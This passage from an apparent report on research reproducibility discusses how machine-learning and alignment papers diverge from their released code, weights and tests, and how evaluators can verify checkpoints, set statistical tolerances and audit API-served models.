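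It isn't yet possible to tell how well the procedure worked. ACM CAIS's *CAIS 2026 Program* lists 63 research papers but does not give the number of artifacts or badges. Around the time of the conference, ACM CAIS's *CAIS 2026 Committees* still listed the evaluators' names as coming soon.

Research on agents will test the rules on computing and secrecy. ACM CAIS prefers artifacts that run on an ordinary laptop or desktop, and asks authors who need more computing power to arrange access with the chairs in advance. Authors may submit proprietary models for evaluation without releasing them publicly. If their software depends on someone else's proprietary product, they must explain how to obtain it and supply a mock version that shows how their software uses it. A mock language model is enough to show that an agent's code runs, but not to reproduce a finding about how the real model behaves.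 For that, evaluators would need access to the same version of the real model, which the company that owns it may have changed or withdrawn by then.

IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, would also suit artifact evaluation, since its topics include interpretability and safe machine learning. Its short announcement for 2026 does not mention artifact evaluation, but an announcement that short might well omit it.

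## How do alignment papers and their released code or checkpoints come to differ?

Most documented mismatches look like accidents. According to *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), the paper and the code are often written by different people. Authors also simplify a method for readability, or change the code and forget to update the manuscript. Hicsonmez and colleagues add that page limits keep some details out of papers, so they appear only in the code.

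Mismatches can be sorted into five kinds:

- The released weights are not the ones that the authors tested or described.
- Someone replaced the weights after publication.
- The code departs from the paper's equations or settings.
- The test differs, for example in its prompt, numerical precision, software library or grader (the person or program that scores the answers).
- The weights match, but the result is unstable across training runs or checkpoints, or depends on a choice that nobody recorded.

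Some of the cases below come from machine learning in general, but the same things can go wrong in an alignment paper.

### Released weights that are not the ones described

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI made for studying how models develop during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a large text collection called the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy, with near-identical documents removed. It released 154 checkpoints of every model, so researchers can follow each one from its random starting weights to the end of training.

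An undated blog post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, reports serious faults in the files for the standard version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In two of the file formats, all the checkpoints contain the same weights, which are almost identical to the final weights of the deduplicated model. In a third, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step.

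These faults could easily produce a false finding. Biderman and colleagues report that, about 45% of the way through training, the accuracy of models of this size and larger began to depend on how often relevant terms appeared in the training data. Nobody could observe that change in identical checkpoints. A researcher who used the third format to study the effect of deduplication would be comparing the deduplicated model with itself. The post gives no date for when the files went wrong, so it is unclear which published studies used the faulty versions. EleutherAI was already fixing the files when the post appeared.

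Researchers tracing the origins of open models suspected that EleutherAI had mistakenly trained the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model on the standard Pile, and the post began as a test of that suspicion. The test involved training the released starting weights on each version of the Pile and measuring which run came closer to the released later checkpoints. The standard Pile run came closer every time. In the best attempt, its distance from the released weights was 2.36, compared with 2.63 for the deduplicated run. In the same test on the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, which nobody suspected, the deduplicated run came closer, as expected.

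The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence", which seems right. No run matched the released weights exactly, partly because the author had at most 16 GPUs and the original training used 64. Splitting the work differently changes the rounding, and the small differences build up. The comparison model was also much smaller than the one under suspicion. So even with public data, public code and help from the developers, retraining could show only which dataset was more likely. A hash of the dataset in the original training log could have settled the question in minutes.

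### Weights replaced after publication

EleutherAI released preliminary Pythia weights while it was still training the models. It then retrained the whole family and overwrote the public files on 31 March 2023. Biderman and colleagues say they wanted to remove inconsistencies between sizes. Three of the models had processed about four million tokens per training step, while the others processed two million. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, had fallen to zero by the end of training in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value in the rest. Pythia was designed for comparing model sizes, and researchers could mistake the effects of these differences for effects of size.

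The retraining took about 272,000 GPU-hours. Biderman and colleagues reran all their experiments on the new models and report that their findings held. They described the changes in an appendix and kept the old weights available under a "v0" label. Even with this careful handling, anyone who had already published results on the preliminary models would now find different weights at the same address.

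Model names and step numbers can also mislead. In January 2023, EleutherAI changed how it counted parameters and renamed its 350M Pythia model 410M. Pythia Paths, an unofficial guide to the models, says that the step labels on three of the v0 models are twice the true number, so a file labelled "step1000" comes from training step 500.

A later replacement of model checkpoints affected a published study. According to Pythia Paths, the pythia-14m and pythia-31m repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026. EleutherAI then moved those models to new addresses and put the standard versions at the original ones.

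PolyPythias examined how much Pythia models vary when researchers retrain them with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. It added nine training runs at each of five sizes and compared them with the original run. Pythia Paths used evaluation files from July 2024, which record the version of the weights tested, to trace the original 14M and 31M models to the deduplicated Pile. The new runs used the standard Pile, so at those two sizes any difference between the original run and the others could come from the data as well as the seed. EleutherAI corrected the models' names more than 19 months after those evaluations.

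Comparisons among the nine new runs are unaffected. Pythia Paths does not report repeating the other comparisons with the right models, so we don't know whether any of the study's conclusions would change.

The tracing worked because the evaluation files identified an exact version of the weights. Other Pythia evaluation files give only the name of a branch, whose contents EleutherAI can change at any time. File hashes would help, but a model whose file has a new hash may behave exactly as before. According to the documentation, one 70M model's final checkpoint is the same as its default download. Their hashes match for one file format but differ for another, possibly because someone converted the files again later.

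### Code that departs from the paper

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a single fact in a language model by altering one of its weight matrices. Researchers also use it to study interpretability and unlearning. By early 2024, several groups had found that certain edits immediately broke the model, causing it to repeat one word endlessly and fail at unrelated tasks. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced this problem, which had looked like a limit of the method, to the released code.

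ROME treats the weight matrix *W* as a lookup table. A key vector represents a prompt such as "The president of the USA is", and a value vector *v* represents the new answer. To make the edit work in different contexts, ROME puts various random phrases in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys. Let *k* be this average and *k*° the key for the prompt alone. According to the paper, ROME should add the following to the matrix:

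Δ = (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* is a matrix that describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The released code instead computes:

Δ = (*v* − *Wk*°) *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*°)

The code uses *k*° in two places where the paper has *k*. The difference is harmless for most prompts, but for others it can produce an enormous change to the matrix. This is because the denominator in the code combines two different keys and can come close to zero, while the one in the paper's formula is always positive. Gupta and colleagues found that the corrected formula made the largest updates smaller by orders of magnitude.

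They read the code after finding no explanation in the mathematics. By then the mismatch had been public for about two years. They compared the two versions on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, using 5,000 edits. The overall score in the table combines whether the model produced the new fact, whether it still did so when the prompt was rephrased, and whether unrelated facts stayed intact.

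| Test on GPT-J | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Successful edits, each on a fresh model | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Overall score, each on a fresh model | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Successful edits, all on the same model | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Overall score, all on the same model | 57.5 | 80.2 |

The claim that ROME can edit single facts still holds. On GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, the correction made almost no difference to single edits. But the correction did overturn the later belief that ROME itself causes sudden collapse after many edits in a row. Gupta and colleagues still saw the model get gradually worse with the corrected code, which they regard as a real limit of the method.

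Using the averaged key throughout, as the paper's formula does, kept models stable in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), but most of the edits that had caused collapses then failed to take hold. Editing used prompts with random phrases in front, while testing used the prompt alone. Adding a random phrase at test time raised the success rate for these edits to 100% on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the new fact survived rephrasing in only 17% and 33% of cases, respectively.

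Mismatched settings are easier to spot than a wrong variable in an equation. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents reproduce results from 36 ICML 2026 spotlight papers. One of these papers gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but the released training scripts and 171 saved configuration files all use 0.001. Because so many files match, the error is more likely to be in the paper.

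The current code for another paper, on a model called HELIX, had settings that did not match the experiment. An AI agent searched the repository's history and found an earlier version with the architecture that the paper describes. Using that version's settings reduced the error on one test from 0.153 to 0.130, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues expected from repeated runs. The HELIX team had probably kept developing the code after finishing the experiments. The search would have been unnecessary if the paper had given the exact version.

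### Tests run differently

A released test can give a different result from the paper's even if the model is right. In the code for one of the ICML papers, on removing unnecessary parts of a neural network, the test script treats all 10,000 validation images as the same class. An agent that ran the script as released got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898. After another agent sorted the images into their correct classes, the loss was 2.288, close to the published 2.303. The authors probably sorted the images on their own computer and left that step out of the release. The paper's conclusion stands, but anyone who trusted the released test would have thought the result was badly wrong.

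Authors may also release code that runs the experiment but does not calculate the number in the paper. For a method called SCIQL, the published figures are averages over six criteria and five random seeds. The released code does not compute these averages, so an AI agent trying to reproduce the result had to guess how the figures were calculated. It used one criterion, one seed and the wrong column of the output, and got 19.7 where the paper has 58.6. A later attempt with the full procedure written down got 55.7.

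Some omissions are less innocent. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that, in their experience, image-segmentation researchers sometimes raise a benchmark score by averaging a model's predictions over several altered copies of each image, then leave that step out of the public code. The basic method may still reproduce perfectly on another dataset, so the release looks complete. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens.

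Small changes to the prompt or the software can change a language model's results. The grader is a particular concern in alignment papers, many of which use another language model to judge whether an answer is deceptive or harmful. If a paper doesn't record the grader's exact version and instructions, someone who tests the right checkpoint with the right questions may still get a different score.

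### Results that move although the weights match

The most thorough check of released weights comes from unlearning research. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) audited image classifiers from which other researchers had tried to remove the influence of some training images. Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy on the removed images, the remaining training images, and new test images. Shen and Li found only two public releases, MU-Bench and Unlearning Comparator, that gave these accuracies for each checkpoint in a form outsiders could reproduce.

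The researchers first loaded each checkpoint's weights and reran the accuracy tests. They accepted a checkpoint only if every result was within 2 percentage points of the published one.

| Release | Checkpoints tested | Checkpoints that matched |
|---|---|---|
| MU-Bench, CIFAR-100 images | 72 | 71 |
| MU-Bench, CIFAR-10 images | 205 | 150 |
| Unlearning Comparator, CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 42 |
| Total | 327 | 263 (80%) |

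The unlearning method SalUn accounts for 63 of the 64 failures. In MU-Bench, 54 of the 55 failed SalUn checkpoints failed only on the removed images, and their other two results matched almost exactly. Shen and Li conclude that the weights loaded correctly but the release does not document which images are in SalUn's removed set. These failures therefore probably result from differences in the test rather than in the model.

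All 72 CIFAR-100 checkpoints in the table had passed MU-Bench's own standard for successful unlearning. Shen and Li also tested 73 that had failed it. Of these, 42 matched their published numbers and 31 did not, and 30 of those 31 were again SalUn checkpoints. Another 35 checkpoints had no usable results to compare.

Image preparation affected scores even for models that matched their published results. The original MU-Bench model, before any unlearning, scored 83.28% on the test images, exactly as published. When Shen and Li prepared the images in two slightly different ways, it scored 82.17% and 81.31%.

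Apart from SalUn, nearly every checkpoint matched. This is encouraging, but researchers who publish results for each checkpoint are probably more careful than most.

Shen and Li then tested how stable the matching results were. The classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using a stored average and variance. These statistics come from images the model has processed and are not trained like the weights, so they can go out of date when an unlearning method changes the weights. Shen and Li left the released weights unchanged, recalculated the statistics from images the model was not supposed to unlearn, and repeated the tests.

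They did this ten times for each of 221 MU-Bench checkpoints, with a new random sample each time. A result counted as moved only if it rose by more than 1.2 percentage points in all ten attempts. They chose 1.2 points because it was the typical spread between random seeds in the main release. If a checkpoint's true shift were exactly 1.2 points, each attempt would have a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold, and all ten would exceed it with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

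Accuracy on the removed images changed for 47 of the 221 checkpoints (21%), by a median of 2.2 points. One method showed no meaningful change on average, but accuracy changed for 8 of its 45 CIFAR-100 checkpoints.

Recalculating the stored statistics changed the results because the stored ones were out of date, and the size of the change tracked how far they had drifted from the recalculated ones. Shen and Li also tested a worrying alternative, that the stored statistics had preserved traces of the removed images. Including removed images in the sample used for the recalculation changed the results by only 0.015 points on average, and by 0.057 points when every removed image was included.

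The recalculation changed few conclusions. A checkpoint passes MU-Bench if its accuracy on removed images is within 5 points of its accuracy on test images. One checkpoint passed as released, with a gap of 4.1 points, and failed after the recalculation, with a gap of 5.7. Shen and Li found 14 possible changes of verdict. Twelve remained when they started from the published figures, and only two of those were also larger than the change that recalculation causes in models with nothing removed. In a separate set of 45 checkpoints that they trained to be near the pass mark, 20 moved but no verdict changed.

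Shen and Li present the recalculation as an equally defensible choice, so it would be wrong to call the published numbers errors. But readers can't tell which choice produced them. Of 19 unlearning papers that used this kind of network and compared it with a retrained model, only four mentioned the stored statistics. The size of the effect also depends heavily on how the audit is done. The first version of Shen and Li's test was faulty, and fixing it cut the largest average shift for any method from 5.0 points to 2.5.

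Shen and Li state that their findings do not carry over to language models, which use other kinds of normalisation that store no such statistics. They also looked for a similar effect in the scaling factors that software calculates when it compresses a model to lower precision. They found none in 118 compressed image models, including 47 built on the transformer design that language models use. The matching step would still work for language models if researchers published the results for each checkpoint.

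Language models can also develop differently when only the random seed changes. According to Pythia Paths' summary of the PolyPythias results, most training runs followed similar paths, but two of the runs at the 410M size had sudden spikes in loss and developed differently. An interpretability finding from one released 410M checkpoint may therefore not hold for a model trained with another seed, and re-evaluating the same checkpoint would not show this.

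### How common are mismatches?

*ReproBridge* provides the best recent figures for machine learning. Wang and colleagues selected 1,463 measurements from the main tables of 36 papers. Five people, working separately with help from AI coding tools, tried to reproduce each one. If a paper and its code differed, they followed the paper.

| Outcome | Measurements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the paper, with little variation between reruns | 701 | 47.9% |
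| Matched the paper, but reruns varied by more than 10% | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but did not match | 183 | 12.5% |
| Could not run because of missing files, dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

Of the 1,212 measurements that produced a number, 15% did not match the paper. That is close to the one in six that Olszewski and colleagues found in security papers. But the standard for a match was looser when results varied widely between reruns. Wang and colleagues counted a published figure as a match if it fell within *x* ± max(3.04*s*, 0.01|*x*|), where *x* is the average of the five reruns and *s* is their standard deviation.

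The sample also favours papers that are easier to reproduce. Wang and colleagues considered only spotlight papers with code, then dropped 14 of the 50 they drew because of missing artifacts, heavy computing needs or closed models.

In a separate analysis, AI agents compared each of the 36 papers with its code without running anything. They recorded 238 contradictions, nearly seven per paper on average. They counted a contradiction only when the paper stated something explicitly and the code did something else, and they separately listed 44 missing implementations and 11 details that the papers did not mention. The most common contradictions concerned hyperparameters (41, across 26 papers), the training objective (41) and the data (40). In one case, the code squares a distance that the paper describes as unsquared, which changes what the model learns.

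No person validated the 238 contradictions, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as an error rate. Many could be false alarms. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI systems that look for such differences, and 21 of the 67 reports from the simplest multi-agent system were invalid. A genuine contradiction may also have no noticeable effect on the result. The agents rated 73 of the 238 contradictions as highly severe from reading the code, but nobody ran experiments to measure the effects.

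Liu and colleagues' own system reported 48 differences in 20 papers from recent conferences, including ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026. They counted 45 as valid, or a little over two per paper. They don't explain how they chose the papers, so this figure may not be typical either. It is much lower than the ReproBridge average, perhaps because the two teams used different definitions and only Liu's team removed false alarms.

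Baumgärtner and Gurevych use a narrower definition that excludes ordinary bugs and any default setting that a user can change to match the paper. They collected 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers, mostly in AI. In 55% of them, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, either the paper or the code left out an important step. About half of the 92 concerned the core algorithm or the loss function, which defines what training minimises.

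These are collected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are. Fifty came from 171 reports on attempts to reproduce a paper, so at most 29% of the reports contributed one. The other 42 came from more than 10,000 GitHub issues. Many mismatches probably go unreported, since most people who download code want to use it and have no reason to compare it closely with the paper.

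Authors may not regard the differences as mistakes. In bioinformatics, *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) finds that the most common cause of inconsistency is a detail the authors considered inessential. It is hard to judge in advance whether a detail is inessential. In ROME, the difference involving the averaged key hardly affected the original experiments and became serious only when others made thousands of edits.

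None of these studies gives a rate of discrepancies for alignment papers, and nobody appears to have measured one. The ICML sample seems to include at least one paper on safety training for language models, but Wang and colleagues classify the contradictions by type, not subject. The general figures suggest that small differences between paper and code are normal in machine learning, but they don't measure how often such a difference would change a paper's conclusion.

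## Which of these mismatches would an evaluation catch?

Evaluators can run six checks on a released model. The quickest takes minutes, while the most demanding can take as many resources as the original research. The quick checks would have caught several of the documented mismatches, but they reveal very little about how the model was trained.

### Six checks in order of cost

Evaluators first check that the archive holds every promised file and record a hash of each one. This takes minutes and can expose errors before anyone runs the model. The duplicate Pythia checkpoints, for example, would probably have had identical hashes.

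The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Shen and Li trained 90 pairs of image classifiers. The two models in each pair had identical trainable weights, with matching hashes, but different batch-normalisation statistics, and their test accuracy differed by between 9.5 and 75.8 points.

A paper must also point to a version that can't change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) compares the options in Git, a version-control system. Git identifies each commit, a saved state of a repository, by a hash of its contents, so the identifier always leads to the same files. A branch changes as authors add commits, and they can also move or delete a tag, the label that usually marks a release.

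Next, evaluators load the checkpoint and try a few inputs. This shows whether the files are complete and whether the model has the size and architecture that the paper describes. A different checkpoint of the same model would also load without errors, so a successful load doesn't show that the checkpoint is the one used in the paper.

Re-evaluating the checkpoint on the paper's own tests takes more GPU time, but not much. By the earlier estimate, a language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 23 minutes of idealised GPU time to answer 10,000 questions. Using part of one GPU, Shen and Li recalculated the statistics of 15 image classifiers and retested them in 56 minutes, or less than four minutes each.

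Comparing the code and configuration with the paper takes people's time instead, because an evaluator has to find each of the paper's equations, settings and data-processing steps in the code. Settings are fairly quick to check, but a mistake in implementing an equation, like the one in ROME's code, can go unnoticed for years.

Retraining can mean a short run on a small model or a repeat of the whole experiment. A small run shows that the training code works, and perhaps that the method has some effect, but it can't confirm a result about a much larger model. Evaluators can also save computing by repeating only parts of the original run. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, the trainer saves the state of the run at regular intervals and publishes a single hash that covers all the saved states. Auditors then repeat a random selection of the intervals. Because the hash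 is published first, the trainer can't alter the saved states after learning which intervals the auditors picked. Alignment researchers could allow the same check if they kept the order of the data and the optimiser's state (the running totals that help determine each update) as well as the weights.

Evaluators can also inspect provenance records, such as training logs. They can read a log in minutes and may learn something from it that they couldn't learn by retraining. But authors have to keep these records while they do the work, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

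### What each check would catch

In the table, "partly" means that a check catches some of the documented cases, or catches them only under certain conditions. The last column assumes that authors kept a complete and honest record.

| Mismatch | Files and hashes | Load and run | Re-evaluate | Compare code with paper | Retrain | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights are not the ones tested or described | Partly | Rarely | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
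| Weights replaced after publication | Yes, if the paper fixes the version | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Code departs from the paper | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Test differs from the paper's | No | No | Usually | Partly | No | Yes |
| Result is unstable or depends on an unrecorded choice | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, with several seeds | Partly |

**Wrong weights.** Comparing hashes exposes duplicate files, as in the Pythia release, but not a wrong file that is unique. Loading the weights catches only a model of the wrong size or architecture, and the Pythia duplicates were correct in both. An evaluator who tested several of the identical checkpoints would have noticed that the scores never changed. Testing only the final checkpoint might have revealed nothing, since two models that differ only in whether their training data contained duplicates may score much the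 same. Comparing the code with the paper wouldn't reveal that someone had uploaded the wrong file. Retraining gave convincing but inconclusive evidence about Pythia's training data. A hash of the dataset in the original log could have settled the question.

**Later replacement.** An evaluation before publication can't detect a later replacement, but it can make one detectable by recording a hash and archiving a copy of the file. Loading the weights won't reveal the change, because both versions load. Re-evaluation reveals it only if the scores move, and the main findings on Pythia held after EleutherAI retrained the whole family. Neither the code nor a new training run shows which file was at an address last year. For the two smallest Pythia models, the old evaluation files showed this because they recorded the exact version tested.

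**Code that departs from the paper.** Hashing the code or getting it to run won't reveal that it differs from the paper. Re-evaluating a checkpoint doesn't use the training code, and rerunning faulty code will reproduce the published results if they came from that code. ROME's faulty code still made nearly all single edits successfully. Comparing the code closely with the paper catches such cases, including the tenfold difference in learning rate. Retraining helps if the evaluator follows the paper where it conflicts with the code, or if the authors changed the code after the experiment, as the HELIX team probably did. A provenance record would have identified the right version of HELIX, but it can't show that the code matches the paper.

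**A different test.** The files may be intact and the model may run, so the first sign of trouble is usually a wrong score. Re-evaluation exposed the script that put 10,000 images in one class and the SalUn checkpoints that failed on the removed images, but it can't always show whether the test or the weights are at fault. It also misses the problem when authors leave out a step that raised their score on one benchmark and the evaluator tests the basic method on another. Reading the code can reveal that a step is faulty or that one mentioned in the paper is missing, but it can't reveal a step that both the paper and the code omit. Retraining doesn't help because the weights are fine. A record of the exact prompts, grader and script would show how the tests differ.

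**An unstable result.** Hashes and a successful start don't show whether a result is stable. Repeated tests show how much one checkpoint's score varies, but only retraining the model shows what another seed would have produced. PolyPythias added nine training runs at each model size for this purpose. Comparing the paper with the code can expose an undocumented choice, such as the method for calculating batch-normalisation statistics. A record of every run, including discarded ones, shows whether the paper reported an unusually good one, but not why the results varied.

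### What a matching score leaves open

Re-evaluation is much better at exposing a bad release than at confirming how researchers made a good one. If a checkpoint scores 70% where the paper reports 92%, something is wrong with the weights or the test. Even if it scores 92%, the researchers may have used a different dataset than the one the paper describes or kept the best of twenty runs.

Hicsonmez and colleagues think it is hardly possible to work out from a model's weights alone how it was trained and on what data. Researchers have also used membership inference, which looks at how a model responds to a particular example, to try to tell whether that example was in the training data. According to work cited in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), this method can neither reliably confirm nor reliably rule it out.

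In ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues don't accept a successful test of a released checkpoint as proof that the training reproduces. Of the 1,029 published measurements they matched, 398 needed only an evaluation and 631 needed the full procedure.

Similarly, a hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but it doesn't prove that the authors tested that file. If they test one checkpoint and upload another, they can still publish a valid hash of the wrong one. A simple remedy is for the test script to hash the weights as it loads them and save that hash beside the scores.

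### How close is close enough?

Suppose a paper reports that a model refuses 92% of 500 harmful requests, and an evaluator who tests the released checkpoint finds 88%. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The 4-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. With 50 prompts, the standard error would be 6 points and the same gap only 0.7 standard errors.

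The smaller test would still not be a successful reproduction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from an 8-point rise in refusals to a 16-point fall, so the released model could be far less safe than the one in the paper. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids counting such a result as a match by using equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept and declare a match only if the data rule out a larger one. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the 1.9-point standard error here were too small by that much, the gap would be only 0.8 to 1.3 standard errors.

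Treating the two tests as independent also wastes information, because they used the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the model's answers to a given question. An evaluator who repeats a test on the same questions has to allow only for the second kind. The choice of questions affects whether the 92% would hold for other harmful requests, which is a separate issue.

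If the authors release the outcome for each prompt, the evaluator can compare the two tests pair by pair. Let *b* be the number of prompts that the model refused in the paper's test but answered in the evaluator's, and let *c* be the number that changed the other way. If only chance is at work, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. The imbalance, in standard errors, is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

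A fall from 460 refusals to 440 means *b* − *c* = 20. If 25 prompts changed one way and 5 the other, *z* is about 3.7, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If 60 changed one way and 40 the other, *z* is 2.0, and pairing has no advantage over an unpaired test. Pairing helps most when the model answers most prompts consistently.

Averaging several answers to each question also helps researchers detect smaller differences. In Wang's example, based on a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

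*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often refusals change by chance. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. Even at zero, 5% to 12% of prompts got different labels across the five runs, rising to 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1. The labels were refusal, partial answer and full compliance, so not every change was from a refusal to a harmful answer.

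Some of the changes came from the grader, which was another language model. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the tested models, the refusal rate was 83.1% with one grader and 79.3% with another. That 3.8-point difference, with no change to the model, is nearly as large as the 4-point gap in the invented example. Before attributing a gap to the checkpoint, an evaluator should rescore the authors' saved answers with the grader used for the new ones.

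### Why identical tests give different answers

A temperature of zero and a fixed seed don't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of additions on a GPU depends on the hardware, the software and often the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together). When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model outputs, and everything after it may change.

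Research by the company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), found that online services give varying answers mainly because batch size changes. In one experiment from that research, cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at zero temperature produced 80 different answers. Special software can make the calculation independent of batch size, but the answers are identical only if the hardware and the rest of the software also stay the same.

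Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much four models' scores varied at zero temperature across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 maths problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the four models' standard deviations ranged from 0.8 to 1.6 points. With 32-bit numbers, none exceeded 0.3 points on that set.

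If refusal rates varied by about 1 point in this way, two honestly reported tests on different machines would typically differ by about 1.4 points, so a 4-point gap would still be surprising. Refusal rates may vary less than maths scores, since the first few words often determine whether an answer is a refusal, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

Evaluators can't always switch to 32-bit numbers, which need more memory. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried a less demanding fix for differences between two 16-bit formats. They recalculated only the model's last layer at higher precision, and only when the leading tokens were nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

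The most practical approach is to run the checkpoint several times and use the measured spread to set the tolerance. By the rule that Wang and colleagues used in ReproBridge, five runs averaging 88% would match a published 92% only if their standard deviation were at least 1.3 points. Repetition doesn't remove every error, however. Wang and colleagues write a measured result as

*Y* = *μ* + *D* + *ε*

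where *μ* is the expected result of the experiment as the paper describes it, *D* is the shift caused by doing something differently, and *ε* is random variation. Averaging reduces the effect of *ε* but leaves *D* unchanged. The wrong grader or prompt would shift all five runs by about the same amount.

### When the number is right and the explanation is wrong

For an interpretability paper, a matching number may be even weaker evidence for the main claim. Suppose a paper reports that a probe trained on a model's internal activity identifies deceptive statements with 95% accuracy, and concludes that the model has an internal representation of deception. The tolerance for the accuracy figure can be tight because the text is fixed and nobody samples new answers. If the probe classifies 1,000 statements and the evaluator gets 93%, rounding is unlikely to explain the 20 extra errors. The independent-samples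 formula would put that gap at only 1.9 standard errors, so it might pass as chance.

Even if the evaluator reproduces the 95% accuracy exactly, the probe may not be detecting deception. If most of the deceptive statements in the dataset were longer than the honest ones, the probe may have learned to detect length. To test this, the evaluator would need new statements in which length and deception are uncorrelated. If accuracy on those fell to 55%, close to guessing, the explanation that the probe detects deception would have failed, although the published number was correct.

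The same can happen with a circuit, a small part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. Authors might show that the model keeps 90% of its performance when they replace all activity outside the circuit with average values. An evaluator could reproduce the 90% and still not know whether a random circuit of the same size would do as well, or whether the score would fall sharply with a different kind of replacement. Both comparisons take fairly little work once the artifact works, but an evaluator who only follows the appendix would make them only if the authors had listed them.

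Shen and Li's unlearning audit also needed a separate experiment to choose between two explanations that fitted the same scores.

### Testing which model produced the answers

Saved answers can supply part of the evidence that a hash lacks. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which checks whether a given model produced a given text. The evaluator runs the prompt and the saved answer through the released checkpoint, with the original random seed and settings, and compares each saved token with the one the checkpoint would have chosen. When the model and settings are right, more than 98% of tokens match. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

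This check would suit artifact evaluation well because processing a finished answer is several times faster than generating one, and authors would only have to save the answers, seeds and settings. At zero temperature, they wouldn't need the seeds. If the tokens matched and the saved answers gave the published score, the evaluator would have good evidence that the authors had released the model they tested.

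Cryptographic proofs could provide such evidence when authors can't release the weights. In *Sable* (2026), the model's owner proves that a fixed set of weights produced an output exactly, and a proof made with other weights fails before the verifier does any heavy computation. Such proofs have been slow to make. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

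Papers about commercial models are harder to check because researchers can reach the model only through an API and have no file to hash. Ristea and Mavroudis sent fixed requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 of the codes that are supposed to identify the system behind each answer. Four of the names included a date, which researchers usually take to mean a fixed version. Even these models each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 19% of a model's answers.

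If the code changes between two tests, an evaluator can't use it to confirm that both reached the same system. A new code doesn't prove that the weights changed, since it can also reflect a change in hardware or software, and OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the code means. Papers on open models have the same problem if they use a commercial model as the grader.

Outsiders can instead test an API by its answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes several approaches. Some compare the answers with profiles of known models. Others compare them with an earlier baseline, which can reveal a change but not identify the model. A provider could try to cheat such tests, and one research team has trained a weaker model to imitate the telltale answers of a stronger one.

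*API-TAIL* (2026) tackles the case in which a provider secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the model that the provider claims to run, and uses them to score how surprising each answer is:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. For each token, *s* is how surprising it is under the claimed model, *H* is the average surprise of a token sampled from that model at that point, and *σ*² is the variance. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all answers together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best centres the scores on zero. Answers that still score above 3 probably came from another model. The auditor flags the provider if more answers score above 3 than an honest provider's settings would produce.

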